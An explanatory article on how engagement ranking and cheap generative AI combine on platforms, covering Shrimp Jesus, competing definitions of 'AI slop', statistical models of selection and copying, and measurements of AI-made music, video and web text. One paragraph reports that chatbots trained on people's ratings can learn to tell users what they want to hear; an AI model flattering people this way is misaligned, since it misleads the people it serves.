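# Generative AI and engagement feedback loops on online platforms

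## What is the feedback loop, and who does the selecting?

An engagement feedback loop is a cycle on an online platform in which people's reactions to posts determine which posts spread, and the posts that spread shape what people make next. The cycle is older than generative AI. In 2016, teenagers in Macedonia who did not care who won the American election published sensational stories about it because Facebook users clicked on them and advertisers paid for the clicks. Generative AI increases the supply of posts. Someone who once had to write, find or steal material can now generate a new picture in seconds, post dozens a day and see which ones spread.

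A generative model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large collection of text, images or video and can produce new material of the same kind, usually from a short written instruction called a prompt. The same prompt normally gives a different result each time, so users can generate as many variants of one idea as they want. The model provider develops the model and offers it to others. The platform, usually a separate company, hosts posts, decides their order in the feed and often pays the people who made them.

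Platforms record engagement, meaning how users react to each post through views, watch time, likes, comments and shares. Engagement ranking orders a feed by how much engagement the platform's software predicts for each post. Creator payments also depend on engagement. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026), a study of how Reddit users talk about AI material, reports that as of August 2026 creators needed 100,000 views in the past 30 days to qualify for TikTok's Creator Rewards Program. Content farms also profit from attention by publishing large volumes of cheap material, typically through websites crowded with advertisements.

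### One image through the loop

In March 2024, a picture of Jesus underwater, with arms and a torso made of shrimps, spread beyond Facebook and became briefly famous as Shrimp Jesus. Morris (2024), in *Garbage AI posts like Shrimp Jesus are destroying Facebook*, traced the shrimp pictures to a Facebook Page (a public profile that anyone can follow) called "Love God &God Love You". According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How Spammers, Scammers and Creators Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook*, the Page had earlier shared clickbait links to a content farm.

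The loop starts when a producer makes many outputs, without needing to know in advance which will work. The prompts can be short. One, which a reporter took from a YouTube tutorial and the programmer Willison reproduced on a blog, describes an old woman's 104th birthday with a cake, a "realistic family" and "realistic jesus celebrating with her". Images of Jesus made of shrimps appeared, as did Crab Jesus, Watermelon Jesus, Fanta Jesus and Spaghetti Jesus. 404 Media's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is Boosting AI Spam* reported hundreds of spam pages posting dozens of times a day. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) compares the method to opening a lock by trying every combination.

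Next the feed ranks what the producers have posted. Researchers from Stanford and Georgetown wrote in The Conversation that Shrimp Jesus "makes people pause to gawk". Many of those people also like the post or comment on it, which signals to the ranking software that more people might react. Viewers don't have to approve of a post to help it spread. According to Axios' *AI slop is ruining all of our favorite places to scroll* (2025), rewatching a clip to check whether it is fake also counts in its favour. A picture can also reach people who don't follow the account that posted it. *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) cites the company's own figures, which show that posts from sources a user had no connection to rose from 8% of Feed views in mid-2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023.

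After DiResta and Goldstein's team looked at pages of AI-generated miniature cows, without liking or following any of them, Facebook recommended AI-generated pictures on all sorts of subjects rather than more cows. Jason Koebler, a reporter at 404 Media, deliberately liked AI images from a test account, and within hours they made up at least 80% of its feed. This evidence comes from a handful of accounts, all belonging to people looking for the phenomenon. DiResta and Goldstein only "suspect" that predicted engagement explains the recommendations, since outsiders can see what a feed delivers but not the scores behind it.

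The winning posts then attract attention and money. Shrimp Jesus had more than 7,000 likes when Boing Boing's *Do you have time to talk about our lord and savior* (2024) appeared. A picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs and captioned "Made it with my own hands!", drew 209,000 reactions and more than 4,000 comments, according to DiResta and Goldstein. An operator can turn that attention into income by putting a link to an ad-heavy website in the first comment or by collecting a bonus from the platform. Even a post that earns nothing directly may bring followers, who give the next post a larger initial audience.

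Finally, producers copy what succeeds. "Love God &God Love You" had once posted mostly links, but it switched to posting large numbers of photos. By the time of the Boing Boing post, it had moved on from crustaceans to citrus fruit. Across Facebook, the Jesus pictures began with beach scenes and grew steadily more absurd, according to 404 Media's *Why Do Christians Love AI Slop*. People also copy strangers. In 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, a Hindi-language YouTube instructor scrolls through successful pages of AI pictures and tells viewers to build one like them and collect Facebook's "Performance bonus". Tang and Wikström, of Queensland University of Technology, describe a growing industry of such middlemen. Software can also do part of the work. Stanusch and colleagues describe AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, that can research trends,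 generate posts and schedule them. Each copy is a new prompt based on what worked last time, and the cycle repeats.

No single user chose to spread Shrimp Jesus, and it is quite possible that nobody involved wanted it to spread. The operator posted it along with many other things. Each viewer decided whether to stop scrolling, but none decided what anyone else would see. The software added up their reactions by rules that Meta, Facebook's owner, had set without this kind of image in mind.

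Some of the engagement with AI images may have come from bots. Koebler of 404 Media messaged about 300 accounts that had commented on bizarre AI images and got four replies, none of them informative. Many of the profiles showed no recent activity, or only a steady stream of reshared memes. Koebler concluded that bots drive engagement with the bizarre images, while real people fall for the realistic ones. The lack of replies is weak evidence of bots, since many people ignore messages from strangers, though Koebler usually does get answers on Facebook. The explanation in The Conversation, that people stop and stare at strange things, doesn't require bots. Both explanations are probably partly true. An automated "Amen" that the platform fails to detect can raise a post's ranking just as a sincere one does.

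People who run pages of AI-generated images, such as Jesus as a crustacean, will post whatever the feed promotes. DiResta and Goldstein judge that these operators want profit or clout and have no ideological aim. This differs from the deliberate misuse that dominated early worries about image generators, in which someone has a result in mind, such as a fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe, and picks the output that serves it.

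The feed loop also differs from the problem of flattering chatbots. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and because people often rate agreeable answers highly, a model can learn to tell the person in the conversation what they would like to hear. That selection happens during training and changes the model. In the feed loop, selection happens after the model has generated an image, so the model can stay the same. Pictures like Shrimp Jesus might be one in a million of the images a generator produces and still fill a feed.

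### What "worst" can mean

People who complain that feeds reward the worst AI output may mean output that is false, deceptive, harmful or worthless. Output is false if it presents something untrue as fact. It is deceptive if it leads people to a wrong belief, including the belief that a camera recorded it or a person made it by hand. It is harmful if it leaves somebody worse off, and worthless if it gives viewers nothing worth their time.

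These often occur separately. Shrimp Jesus may be worthless, but it is hard to call it false. Beliefnet quotes Brian Fishman, a former policy director at Meta, as saying that AI pictures of Jesus "aren't exactly misinformation, even if folks find them distasteful". 404 Media found an AI-altered photograph of a half-built deck on a page called DIY & Crafts, where commenters, many of them apparently carpenters and contractors, argued in detail about whether the joists would hold. The picture deceived them and wasted some of their expertise. The harm was more serious for the parents of a Reddit user in the material that Li and Banks collected, who gave up prescribed treatments after AI-generated advertisements misled them.

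A remedy for one of these faults may do nothing for another. An "AI-generated" label would have helped the carpenters, but it would do little for Morris, who wanted no AI pictures in the feed at all. Similarly, a study that counts false posts will miss most of what annoys people, if complaints on Reddit are any guide. Li and Banks sorted 516 posts and comments by what users objected to, allowing more than one objection in each. Visual defects such as fused bodies and misspelt signs came up in 108, cruelty or other moral offence in 92, and incoherent storytelling in 63. Factual distortion appeared in only 39, about one in thirteen, and in 35 users objected simply because a machine had made the thing.

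### The dispute over "AI slop"

People usually call this material AI slop, meaning AI-generated content made in bulk with little effort and widely judged to be of little worth. There is no agreement on a more precise definition, and the two most developed attempts take opposite approaches.

Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that anyone will ever draw a firm line between slop and everything else, so they propose three features that give slop a family resemblance. The first is superficial competence. The output displays a skill that a person would need training to acquire, but has little substance or intention underneath. For example, a work memo has good grammar, and "even Shrimp Jesus is photorealistic". The second is asymmetric effort, which means that the output took far less work than it would have taken without AI, although a producer may still labour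 over prompts to get the right sloppy effect. The third is mass producibility, which means that the material suits a system of bulk production and distribution, even when a particular item is meant for an audience of one.

None of those three features makes slop bad for the person who watches it, and Kommers and colleagues think much of it meets a real demand. Their argument is economic. Somebody would enjoy each of a vast range of very specific things, but most have too small an audience to cover the cost of production, so nobody makes them. When that cost falls almost to nothing, they get made. Their examples include a conversation with a simulated Power Ranger and a lifelike picture of oneself walking on the moon. They also warn that judgments of taste can change. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's paintings as kitsch, but the songs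 are now the Great American Songbook and Rockwell has a museum.

The argument from demand is persuasive for the moonwalk picture, which somebody asked for, but much weaker for Shrimp Jesus, which appeared in the feeds of people who had neither asked for it nor followed the Page that posted it. When someone pauses on a picture, it has caught their eye, but they may not have wanted to see it. Kommers and colleagues come close to conceding this when they observe that content need not be especially rewarding if it is so easy to get, which explains how people can consume a lot of something without wanting it much.

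Li and Banks based their definition of slop on what audiences say about it. They gathered 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit forums between January 2023 and October 2025, and grouped the statements into themes. They define slop as AI-made material that is "audience-contested", has "constitutional defects" and depends on "platform logics" for its existence and spread. Constitutional defects are flaws in the material itself, from melted faces to its non-human origin. Platform logics are the ranking, automation and pay that keep putting it in front of people. Users resented these separately, and some had pressed "not interested" hundreds of times without seeing any change. The definition includes "contested" because opinion was divided, with 68 of the posts and comments expressing enjoyment, including praise for a video of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank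 as "high-quality AI Slop".

The sample leans towards critics, because people who use the phrase "AI slop" in a forum devoted to AI failures have mostly made up their minds already. Li and Banks also acknowledge that their search would have missed users who say "AI spam" or "brainrot" instead. The counts therefore show what kinds of complaint exist, but provide little evidence of how common each is among the public.

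The two definitions also classify some cases differently. The deck photograph has all three of Kommers and colleagues' features from the moment someone makes it, but under Li and Banks's wording it becomes slop only once somebody objects, so a fake that fooled everyone would never qualify. An empty office memo counts as slop for Kommers and colleagues but falls outside Li and Banks's definition, which they wrote for visual material on platforms. DiResta notes in *Shrimp, slop, spam* that platforms cannot leave such distinctions to critics, because they have to decide what to boost and what to push down. A platform can at least estimate how fast an account is posting. Users' objections are harder to act on, because objecting in the comments or sharing a video to mock it adds to its engagement.

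## Why can selection by engagement favour worse outputs?

Engagement ranking promotes worse outputs if the traits that make people react tend to be more common in low-quality posts, and improves the feed if they tend to be more common in high-quality ones. Quality here means whatever a critic cares about, such as truth or whether viewers are glad they saw the post. A post can be worthless without being false, so engagement ranking may favour some faults and not others.

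### Picking the most engaging of many outputs

Suppose a producer generates N pictures and the feed promotes whichever draws the most engagement. Each picture has an engagement score and a quality score, both measured in standard deviations above or below the average picture. The standard deviation is a measure of spread. On a bell curve, or normal distribution, about two-thirds of cases fall within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose also that the scores are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and average quality rises or falls in a straight line as engagement increases. The slope of that line is the correlation, ρ (rho), which lies between −1 and 1.

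Under these assumptions a picture's quality is ρ times its engagement, plus a remainder unrelated to engagement. The feed ranks only by engagement, so it has no tendency to pick pictures with a high or low remainder, and the remainder averages out to zero. That leaves a short formula:

expected quality of the winner = ρ × expected maximum of N draws

The statisticians David and Galambos established the general version. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates it for use in search algorithms.

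The expected maximum is how far above average the highest of N draws from a bell curve will typically be. According to the essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, it is about 2.5 standard deviations for N = 100 and 3.9 for N = 10,000. It has no exact formula, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates it well as (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴ for samples of up to 100 million. This gives 4.9 for a million draws, so each hundredfold increase in N adds less than the one before.

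When ρ is −0.2, a weak negative correlation, the winner's expected quality is −0.50 for N = 100, which is worse than about 69% of the generator's pictures, and −0.77 for N = 10,000, which is worse than about 78%. When ρ is +0.2, the signs flip, and the typical winner is better than about 69% of the pictures for N = 100 and 78% for N = 10,000. If ρ is zero, selection by engagement doesn't change average quality, however many pictures the producer makes.

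Individual winners vary widely around these averages. At ρ = −0.2, the most engaging of 100 pictures has about a 30% chance of being better than the average picture. It is also seldom the worst. Simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* imply that with ρ = −0.25 and 20 pictures, the most engaging picture is the worst about 11% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Likewise, even if ρ is strongly positive, the most popular of a very large number of posts will rarely be the best. The success of a single absurd picture such as Shrimp Jesus is therefore very weak evidence about ρ.

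This result depends on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies what can happen without it. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper treats the measure as the goal plus a gap. In a feed, the measure is engagement, the goal is quality, and the gap is everything else that makes people react, such as shock, luck or a misleading thumbnail. If the gap follows a bell curve and is independent of quality, stricter selection keeps raising quality. But if the gap is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve, the posts at the very top are mostly there because of an extreme gap. Among those posts, engagement and quality can have a zero or negative correlation even though ρ is positive across all posts.

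El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when the gap between measure and goal is heavy-tailed. If the two have a correlation of 0.9, the rule is to keep at least the top 49% of candidates. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that shows someone a few dozen posts out of millions is far more selective than 1%.

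For most of their results, El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that the gap was unrelated to quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that when both follow bell curves and quality varies more than the gap, selection still raises quality without limit, even as the correlation among the top posts falls to zero. They call this outcome benign, but the condition that quality varies more than the gap also guarantees that ρ is positive, which excludes the case that worries critics of feeds. In their heavy-tailed example, extreme gaps occur mostly where quality is low, as they might if the most lurid pictures were also the most careless. Expected quality then falls towards its minimum as selection gets stricter. In one version, once the threshold is high, doubling the engagement a post needs cuts its expected quality to a quarter.

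View counts can be very lopsided without causing this problem, because picking the top post depends only on the order of the posts. The highest of 10,000 draws averages 49.7 from a log-normal distribution, a common model of lopsided quantities, compared with 3.9 from a normal distribution. The simple formula still holds if quality and the logarithm of views are jointly normal. The danger comes from a heavy tail in the gap between engagement and quality, which is much harder to observe than a heavy tail in views.

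### Copying what spread

A producer who draws repeatedly from the same generator can only pick from what it normally makes, whereas copying changes the supply because the next batch starts from the last winner. How quickly a rare kind of output becomes common depends on its relative reach, *r*, which is the average number of views per output of that kind divided by the average for outputs of the other kinds.

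Suppose one kind makes up a share *s* of this month's posts, and count views in units of what an ordinary post receives. This kind collects *rs* views and everything else collects 1 − *s*. If next month's production mirrors this month's views, the kind's new share is

*rs* / (1 + (*r* − 1)*s*)

With *r* = 5, a kind that starts at 1% of outputs grows to 4.8%, then 20%, then 56% in three months. Its ratio to all other outputs starts at 1:99 and multiplies by five each month, to 5:99, 25:99 and 125:99. A kind that starts as one output in a million passes half of all production in the ninth month. When the advantage is much smaller, at *r* = 1.2, a kind that starts at 1% needs 26 months to pass half.

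When *r* is below 1, the loop gradually removes that kind of post. At *r* = 0.5, a share of 20% shrinks to 11%, then 6%, then 3%. The formula doesn't include quality, so feeds would fill with careful explanations if these had five times the reach of other posts.

The example assumes that producers copy perfectly, that *r* never changes and that the audience for the kind never runs out. Real producers do not all respond at once. If only a fifth of production follows last month's views and the rest stays as it was, the kind's share still grows, but more slowly, from 1% to 1.8%, 3.1% and then 5.2%.

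Failed copies make more difference, since a copy can miss whatever made the original work. With *r* still at 5, if half of the copies turn out to be ordinary posts, the kind levels off at 37.5% of production. If more than four in five fail, it dies out. Reposting avoids this risk altogether. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 finding by Facebook that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the popular American pages and groups for Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to repost material that already had high engagement. Reusing a successful prompt is riskier than reposting, because the picture comes out differently each time, but safer than starting from a new idea.

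People also get bored, which can lower *r* as a kind of output spreads. Its growth stops when *r* reaches 1, whether it fills 3% of the feed by then or 30%. Producers can delay this by varying the formula, which may be why the Facebook pictures of Jesus became steadily stranger. The platform can also change *r* suddenly by changing its ranking.

Finally, a kind of output can run out of people who react to it. If a personalised feed shows it only to the fifth of users who stop for it, it could fill those users' feeds completely and still account for only about a fifth of all views. As more producers make it, they also divide the same audience between them, so some will probably leave before it reaches that limit.

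### Creators who mix quality with tricks

Creators can also anticipate what the ranking will reward. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a game in which two or more creators each make one piece of content and decide how much quality and how many gaming tricks to put into it. Gaming tricks, such as clickbait headlines or an offensive tone, raise engagement but make the piece worse for the user. Quality also raises engagement, but at a higher cost to the creator. When a user arrives, the platform recommends the piece with the highest engagement score, leaving out any that this user would rather skip. The creator of the recommended piece receives a prize worth 1, and all the creators pay their production costs whether they win or lose.

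In the simplest version, these quantities add up as follows:

- engagement = quality + tricks
- benefit to the user = quality − tricks/*t* + α
- cost to the creator = quality + γ × tricks

Here *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the baseline benefit of a piece made with no effort. A unit of quality has a cost of 1, and a unit of tricks has a cost of γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Immorlica and colleagues looked for equilibria, in which no creator could do better by changing strategy alone. Creators choose partly at random at equilibrium because a rival could narrowly outdo a predictable piece.

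At equilibrium, pieces with more tricks also have higher quality. A creator adds tricks until the user is about to leave, and can then add more only by raising quality enough to keep the user. With α = 1 and *t* = 1, a user will tolerate one unit of tricks in a piece with no quality, but will tolerate three units only if the piece has at least two units of quality. If all users are alike and tricks cost creators something, this relationship holds for any two pieces that creators might make. If users differ in tolerance, it holds among pieces aimed at the same type of user.

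Immorlica and colleagues checked this prediction against an existing survey in which 1,730 Twitter users answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and in a chronological one. They measured tricks by the users' ratings of how angry each tweet's author seemed, and quality by the number of favourites the tweet received. The correlation between the two measures was 0.13 in the personalised feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones. For non-political tweets, it was only 0.05 in the personalised feeds and indistinguishable from zero in the chronological ones. This is weak support for the theory. Favourites are themselves a form of engagement, so the result could simply mean that angry tweets attract favourites regardless of their quality.

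How users fare depends on what the platform ranks by. The table shows the simple version for two creators and identical users, with *t* = α = 1. The figures are averages for the piece the user sees.

| How the platform chooses | Quality | Tricks | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks free (γ = 0) | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, tricks at half the cost of quality (γ = 0.5) | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
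| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality alone | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Random recommendation gives creators no reason to make an effort, so users get the plain baseline piece. Engagement ranking gets them a better-made piece, but creators add tricks that cancel nearly all of the benefit. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are identical and α is positive, engagement ranking always leaves them worse off than random recommendation. If α is zero or negative, users get no benefit under either system. Effortless AI pictures that nobody enjoys would be an example. When users differ in tolerance, either system can be better for them. The researchers constructed cases of both kinds in a version of the game about watch time with two types of user. The cases where random recommendation is better need the two types to be fairly similar.

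The table also shows that, surprisingly, people see lower-quality content when tricks take more effort. The prize limits how much total effort a creator is willing to make. When tricks take no effort, creators put all of it into quality, because higher quality lets them add more tricks without losing the user. When tricks take effort, less is left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would then waste less effort on working out how to game them. But quality is a poor target on its own. In the table, content is far better made when tricks take no effort, yet users get no benefit from it. Even effortless tricks don't guarantee high quality when users differ widely in how much they tolerate. Immorlica and colleagues give a case with *N* such groups of users where average quality is at most 1/*N*,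 compared with two-thirds when the platform ranks by quality.

All of this assumes that users can judge a piece before they consume it, as Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge. Because users can do so, creators have to offset their tricks with quality. When viewers cannot recognise a fake, like the altered photograph of a deck that carpenters argued over on Facebook, its creator can add as much deception as will pass unnoticed without compensating for it. The game therefore fits clickbait, which people learn to recognise, better than it fits convincing fakes.

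### What cheap generation changes

Generative AI increases the number of candidates, N, which strengthens selection's effect on quality, whether that effect is good or bad. In the bell-curve example, going from 100 pictures to 10,000 makes the effect about 50% larger.

AI also lowers production costs. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models creators who choose between human and AI production. In the model, an AI-made piece costs a fraction of what a human-made one does, and its quality may be higher or lower. Creators may switch to AI in either case. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models creator payments and finds that, at equilibrium, no creator strictly prefers to work without AI.

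Lower costs need not benefit the user. If AI halves the cost of quality in the first row of the table, creators competing for the same prize still spend as much as before, and average quality doubles to 1.33. But they also add enough tricks to offset the gain, so the user's benefit stays at zero.

Easy reuse of other people's work can reduce effort too. Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Content Creation with Spillovers*, study creators whose AI tools draw on what others have posted. A creator who can recombine this material has less reason to work hard, and a careful creator whose work partly helps competitors may then cut back as well. Ohayon and colleagues show that two standard ways of dividing attention, giving it all to the best piece or sharing it in proportion to quality, can leave creators with no stable set of effort levels. Less effort would lower the quality of what people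 upload, even if the feed selected from it perfectly.

Larger numbers and lower costs don't determine whether ρ is positive or negative, so this has to be established from evidence. Cunningham and colleagues gathered evidence at a day-long workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Many participants had found negative correlations between engagement and their companies' quality scores, which might measure clickbait, toxicity or spam. They described these correlations as large, though not universal, and several had seen stronger ones for political and health content. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham says flatly that engagement is "negatively related to quality", but treats sensitive material such as nudity and partisan speech separately. Such material often draws engagement, keeps people coming back and gets fairly positive answers in user surveys. Its ρ could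 therefore be negative by the platform's standards but positive by the users' own.

Some evidence suggests that selection by engagement does not favour worse content. When researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the normal feeds in that experiment also used quality scores, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

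Data from an ordinary feed cannot settle the matter either. Suppose a platform shows any post whose engagement and quality scores add up to more than some threshold. A low-quality post appears only if it is very engaging, and a dull post only if it is very good, so engagement and quality will look negatively related among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated among all posts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* that the feedback loop makes it hard for a live experiment to change one policy while holding everything else fixed. Creators also adapt, so an effect measured in the first weeks may not last. An outsider trying to estimate ρ would do best to start with a random sample of everything people upload, including posts that hardly anyone saw.

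## How much AI-generated material is uploaded, and how much of it is seen?

Reports that AI has taken over some part of the internet usually rest on one of three quantities, and often confuse them. The share of uploads is the fraction of new items that people made with a generative model. The share of recommendations is the fraction of what a platform shows users in feeds, playlists or search results that is AI-generated. The share of views or plays is the fraction of what users watch, read or hear that is AI-generated.

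Comparing uploads with views gives relative reach, *r*. If AI items have a share *u* of uploads and a share *v* of views, then

*r* = [*v* / (1 − *v*)] ÷ [*u* / (1 − *u*)]

If AI items make up half of uploads and half of views, the average AI item gets as many views as the average other item, and *r* is 1. If they make up half of uploads but only 1% of views, *r* is about 0.01, so the average AI item gets one view for every 99 that another item gets. AI items' share of recommendations helps explain such a gap. The platform has limited their reach if it rarely recommends them, but if it recommends them often, the gap is due to people skipping them.

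### Music

Streaming services can see both what distributors deliver and what listeners play, and two have published figures for both. One of them, Deezer, has run its own AI detector since January 2025. In September 2025 it was receiving over 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 28% of all deliveries (Deezer, *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated*, 2025). That rose to almost 75,000 a day, or 44%, in April 2026 (Deezer, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026), and to about 90,000 a day in June, more than half of new uploads at the peak (Deezer, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026). These figures imply that other tracks stayed between roughly 75,000 and 95,000 a day throughout, so AI music has added to human music rather than replaced it.

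Fully AI-generated tracks get between 1% and 3% of plays on Deezer. In 2025, the company judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent, meaning faked to collect royalties, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. If the 85% still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks is below half a percent of all plays.

Apple Music's numbers are similar. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music* reports that Oliver Schusser, the vice president in charge of the service, told Billboard in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks it receives are "100% AI". 9to5Mac quotes him as saying, with a warning about rounding, that AI music is "below 0.5% of usage". TechRadar's *‘Every label in the world is delivering AI’* gives this as 0.5% of users, which is a different measure and probably far too low. Deezer's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people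 who joined in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

AI-generated tracks can reach most listeners even if they make up a tiny share of plays. If one track in 600 is AI-generated and each saved track is an independent draw, someone with 500 saved tracks has about a 57% chance of having at least one AI-generated track.

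Taken at face value, *r* is about 0.01 or less on Apple Music and between 0.01 and 0.03 on Deezer, but the Deezer figure is weak evidence of what listeners or an ordinary ranking would choose. Deezer deliberately keeps AI-generated music's share of recommendations close to zero by excluding every track it detects from algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. This policy covered more than 42 million tracks by August 2026, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. The company credits the policy for the low share of plays.

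The comparison for both services also sets new tracks against plays of the whole catalogue, which includes decades of older music. Suppose that half of recent tracks on Deezer are AI-generated. If all recent tracks together got only 2% to 6% of plays, the AI tracks would have the same reach as the others. If recent tracks got a quarter of plays, *r* would be between 0.04 and 0.14. AI tracks would still have far less reach than other recent tracks, but the gap would be much smaller than in the headline numbers.

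Detector mistakes hardly affect the upload figure. Deezer says its tool misses about 2 AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than 1 human track in 10,000. With 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human tracks arriving in a day, the tool would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. Deezer sells the detector and reported these rates itself. The count covers only fully AI-generated tracks, not songs that people made with some help from AI.

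### Video and images

The best figures for video come from outsiders, who can see what a platform shows them but can't count everything people upload. The best known are in Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025. Kapwing sells video-editing software, so some of its customers presumably compete with the channels it criticises. Its researchers opened a new YouTube account and went through the first 500 Shorts (brief vertical videos). They counted 104 as AI-generated (21%) and 165 as brainrot (33%).

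Kapwing uses "AI slop" for careless, low-quality AI material meant to farm views and subscriptions or sway political opinion, and "brainrot" for compulsive nonsense that is often, but not always, AI-made. A news report on the study, *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users*, counts AI slop as part of brainrot, so the two percentages overlap and should not be added. Kapwing describes the 104 videos as AI-generated in one place and treats them as slop in another, so it is unclear whether a carefully made AI video would have counted.

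One new account is a weak sample. YouTube had no viewing history for it, whereas most viewing presumably happens on accounts with a long history. The feed also seems to have changed during the test, since none of the first 16 videos was AI-generated or brainrot. If every video had had a one-in-three chance of being brainrot, the first 16 would all be free of it in only about one test in 600. Perhaps the tester lingered on certain videos and the feed adjusted. A second account could have been shown a quite different mix.

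Kapwing also checked the 100 most popular channels in each country, about 15,000 in all, and found that 278 of them, just under 2%, posted nothing but AI slop. Together, these channels had more than 63 billion views. Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey in human situations, had the most views, 2.07 billion. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel in which cute pets defeat wild animals, had 2.02 billion from 140 videos. Cuentos Facinantes, a Spanish-language channel of Dragon Ball videos, had the most subscribers, 5.95 million.

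This list includes only successes and leaves out operators whose AI videos nobody watched, so it shows how far such videos can spread but not how far they usually do. Kapwing also cites a Guardian analysis, which found that nearly one in ten of the world's fastest-growing YouTube channels in July showed only AI-generated content. However, ranking by growth favours new channels, and most channels devoted to AI video are new.

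In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues at the research group AI Forensics audited search results on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. They used new accounts to search for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #health and #history, and examined the top 30 results for each. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery. The share on Instagram was far lower, between 2% and 5% depending on which of the audit's figures is used.

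Two people judged each post without seeing its hashtags or any AI label. After a trial round, they disagreed on about 4% of posts and settled those by discussion. They could count only the fakes they recognised, so the most convincing ones may be missing.

The researchers studied search pages rather than feeds because feeds depend heavily on what each user has watched. They chose the hashtags partly because AI images on those subjects had already gone viral, which probably raised the total. The amount of AI imagery varied widely by subject. In the second round of searches in Poland, it appeared in about 3% of results for health and over 53% for one hashtag about the pope.

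The count also depends on whether it includes posts that mix AI and ordinary imagery. In the first TikTok collection, 60 of the 183 posts with AI imagery also contained ordinary pictures or footage. Leaving those out would cut the AI share from 25% to 17%. Counting only disclosed AI posts would cut it further, because about half of the AI posts on TikTok carried no label or other notice.

### Web text

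Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in a 2022 report that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). For articles, the best current estimate is about half. The marketing agency Graphite ran three AI detectors on 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* finds that 49.9% of those published in the first quarter of 2026 were primarily AI-generated. The share rose to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and to 48% within two years, but has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

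Graphite tested the detectors on articles from before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote, and on articles it had generated itself. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 1.7% of the human articles and missed 1.1% of the AI ones. Correcting for both errors changes the estimate by less than half a percentage point. The errors would matter much more where AI text is rare. If only 1% of articles were AI-generated, the same detectors would flag more than 2.5%, and most of the flagged articles would be written by people. Graphite did not test the detectors on AI drafts that a person had rewritten, though many people may now write this way.

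Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages of all kinds from the Internet Archive and judged each by its longest paragraph. Using a detector from the company Pangram, they classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, when Graphite's figure for articles was already near 50%. Only 17.6% were completely AI-generated, according to *Dead Internet Theory Is 17% of the Way to Becoming Reality*, a news report on the study, so about half of the 35% were AI-assisted. But when Graphite ran a Pangram detector on its own sample, it found AI-assisted text in just 1.9% of articles. The two studies used different kinds of page and different cut-off points, but a gap that large suggests that counts of AI-assisted text are much less reliable than counts of fully AI-generated text.

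Dolezal and colleagues had people check factual claims from their monthly samples and found no significant link between the share of AI text and the rate of false claims. With only 33 months of data, they could have missed a modest link.

Counts of content farms are a narrower measure. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has identified 3,006 AI content farms using Pangram's detector followed by human review. It lists a site only if the site has a substantial amount of AI-produced content, there is strong evidence that this content is published without significant human oversight, and the site meets other criteria. The list can therefore miss sites whose operators tidy up the text.

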